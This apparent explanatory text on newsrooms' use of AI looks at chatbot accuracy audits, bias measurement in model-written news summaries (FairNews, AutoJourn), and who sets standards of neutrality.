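Results from more recent audits are mixed. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and rated the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Repeating the questions also revealed inconsistent answers, which a single round would have missed. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and the company NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the more widely seen AI summaries above search results did worse.

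### Why the error rates are higher than for single articles

A significant issue in 45% of answers sounds far worse than the browser summaries, in which the article contradicted only 2.5% of sentences. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. A browser summary had about ten sentences, so if errors were independent, the share of summaries with at least one contradicted sentence would be

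> 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

The 22% is close to the 20% of assistants' answers that had significant accuracy problems. The browsers did better than this comparison suggests, because most of their mistakes were small, and the 20% excludes minor ones. Some summaries may also contain several errors, in which case fewer than 22% of summaries had any.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from finding and combining sources, which a browser assistant with one article open doesn't have to do. Sourcing was the most common fault in the broadcasters' study, and the chatbots also had trouble telling which pages were current. In May 2025, three of the four chatbots told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The questions they answered worst included the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, because articles from different days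 gave different numbers.

This is a reason for newsrooms to prefer a tool that summarises one approved article at a time. An editor can then check the draft against a single source, whereas an answer that combines articles may have to be checked against five.

### Written instructions against bias

Editors can also write the criteria and have the model apply them, as the European broadcasters planned to do for their 2,000 stories a day. They would agree on a rule, test it on past stories, run it on every new story and review the doubtful cases. Anyone can read the rule and object to it. But the rule can't correct a bias it doesn't cover, and it works only if the model follows it.

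Huang and colleagues tested instructions of this kind on FairNews, their collection of news articles grouped by event, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets represented for each event. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarised each group. Software then measured five things:

- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- how evenly the summary represented left, centre and right
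- how closely it matched the political mix of the articles
- how many of the people, places and organisations in the articles it named
- whether it treated the most prominent of them as favourably or unfavourably as the articles did

When asked only for a summary, the models gave too little space to centrist material and too much to partisan material. Kennedy and colleagues found the opposite, a pull towards the centre, perhaps because the two studies used different programs to measure slant. No model family did best on all five measures, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest.

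The researchers then tried four instructions on three medium-sized models, one from each family. They told the model to be fair, gave it the role of a fair summariser, set out the task step by step, or told it each publisher's political leaning. The step-by-step instructions gave the most consistent results, but the effects varied by model. Sentiment towards named people and organisations hardly changed. All three models also named fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. An editor who asked for fairness might therefore get a more even-handed summary that left out the riders' group.

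Having the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries worked no better. It made Llama's summaries represent the three sides more evenly, made Gemma's worse on most measures and had little effect on Qwen's. Park and Kim also got uneven results when they tried to reduce outlet-name bias with prompt optimisation, in which a model rewrites the instructions over several rounds.

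Commercial models in late 2026 follow instructions much better than these models, so these failures may not recur. The measurements are also rough. Each article took its political label from its publisher's AllSides rating, and the sentiment measure covered only two names per event. But Huang and colleagues would have missed the drop in coverage if they had measured only balance, so an operator who changes an instruction should test for more than the bias it is meant to fix.

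### A model as the editor's critic

The person and the model can also switch roles. The person writes the item, the model marks phrases that may be slanted and suggests alternatives, and the person accepts or rejects them. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes a few seconds and keeps it from reaching the reader.

Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026), in *AutoJourn*, built a demonstration of such a tool, though it works on articles that GPT-4o has written from Reddit discussions. One program estimates the probability that each sentence is biased. If the user asks for a neutral version, a second program rewrites the sentences it has flagged, with a GPT model as a fallback for difficult ones. The score for success is the relative fall in the first program's estimate:

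> bias reduction = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

If a sentence went from 0.80 to 0.08, for example, the reduction would be 90%. The average reduction was between 82% and 85% for the two rewriting programs alone, and about 92% with the fallback.

These figures show that the rewritten sentences pass the detector, which doesn't prove that the bias was removed. Nobody asked readers whether the new sentences seemed fairer. In one sample, the tool changed "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics" in a sentence about sanctions and tariffs between the United States and China. The relationship is contentious, so the edit removed accurate information. In another, "serves as a poignant example of" became "illustrates", which improves the style more than it reduces political bias.

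A tool that works sentence by sentence also can't detect omissions. It would not flag summary B of the fare story, whose only loaded words are in a claim attributed to the riders. To find the omission, the model would need either the reporter's full story or several outlets' accounts of the meeting, along with an instruction to list what the draft leaves out. Ghosh and colleagues themselves warn against using AutoJourn for high-stakes editorial work without human oversight.

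Some newsrooms use models to look for gaps in their own coverage. The New York Times sends its editors and reporters an automated daily summary of podcasts with a largely male, right-leaning audience, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, told the Reuters Institute that the newsroom had missed how angry half the country was because its journalists all lived inside the M25, the motorway around London. A daily summary of local papers and radio phone-ins might have helped by showing them views they weren't hearing. Another editor from the same newsroom, asked to approve the same stories, would probably have missed the anger too.

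### Who chooses the target

To correct a bias, somebody first has to decide what an unbiased text would look like. The measures in FairNews are based on at least two incompatible answers. Suppose a model summarises five articles on the same event, three from left-leaning outlets, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. A summary that represented the three sides equally would give each a third of the space, while one that matched its sources would give 60% to the left and 20% to each of the others. A similar conflict arises over tone. If all five articles criticise the mayor, a summary written in neutral sentences can't also match their tone.

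Software makes such choices easy to overlook. FairNews uses AllSides' definitions of left, centre and right. AutoJourn's rewriting programs were trained on neutrality edits from Wikipedia, so they largely follow its volunteers' standard of neutral prose. These are reasonable choices for research, but a newspaper that installed either system would be adopting another organisation's standard, perhaps without discussing it.

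Before the Danish publisher JP/Politikens builds an AI tool, it defines the role it wants to play in society, using a framework it calls the Values Compass. A chatbot's operator makes the equivalent decision for readers in many countries, who usually see only the chatbot's answers. If the local site in Norbridge has published its standard, a reader who disagrees with it can write to the editor.
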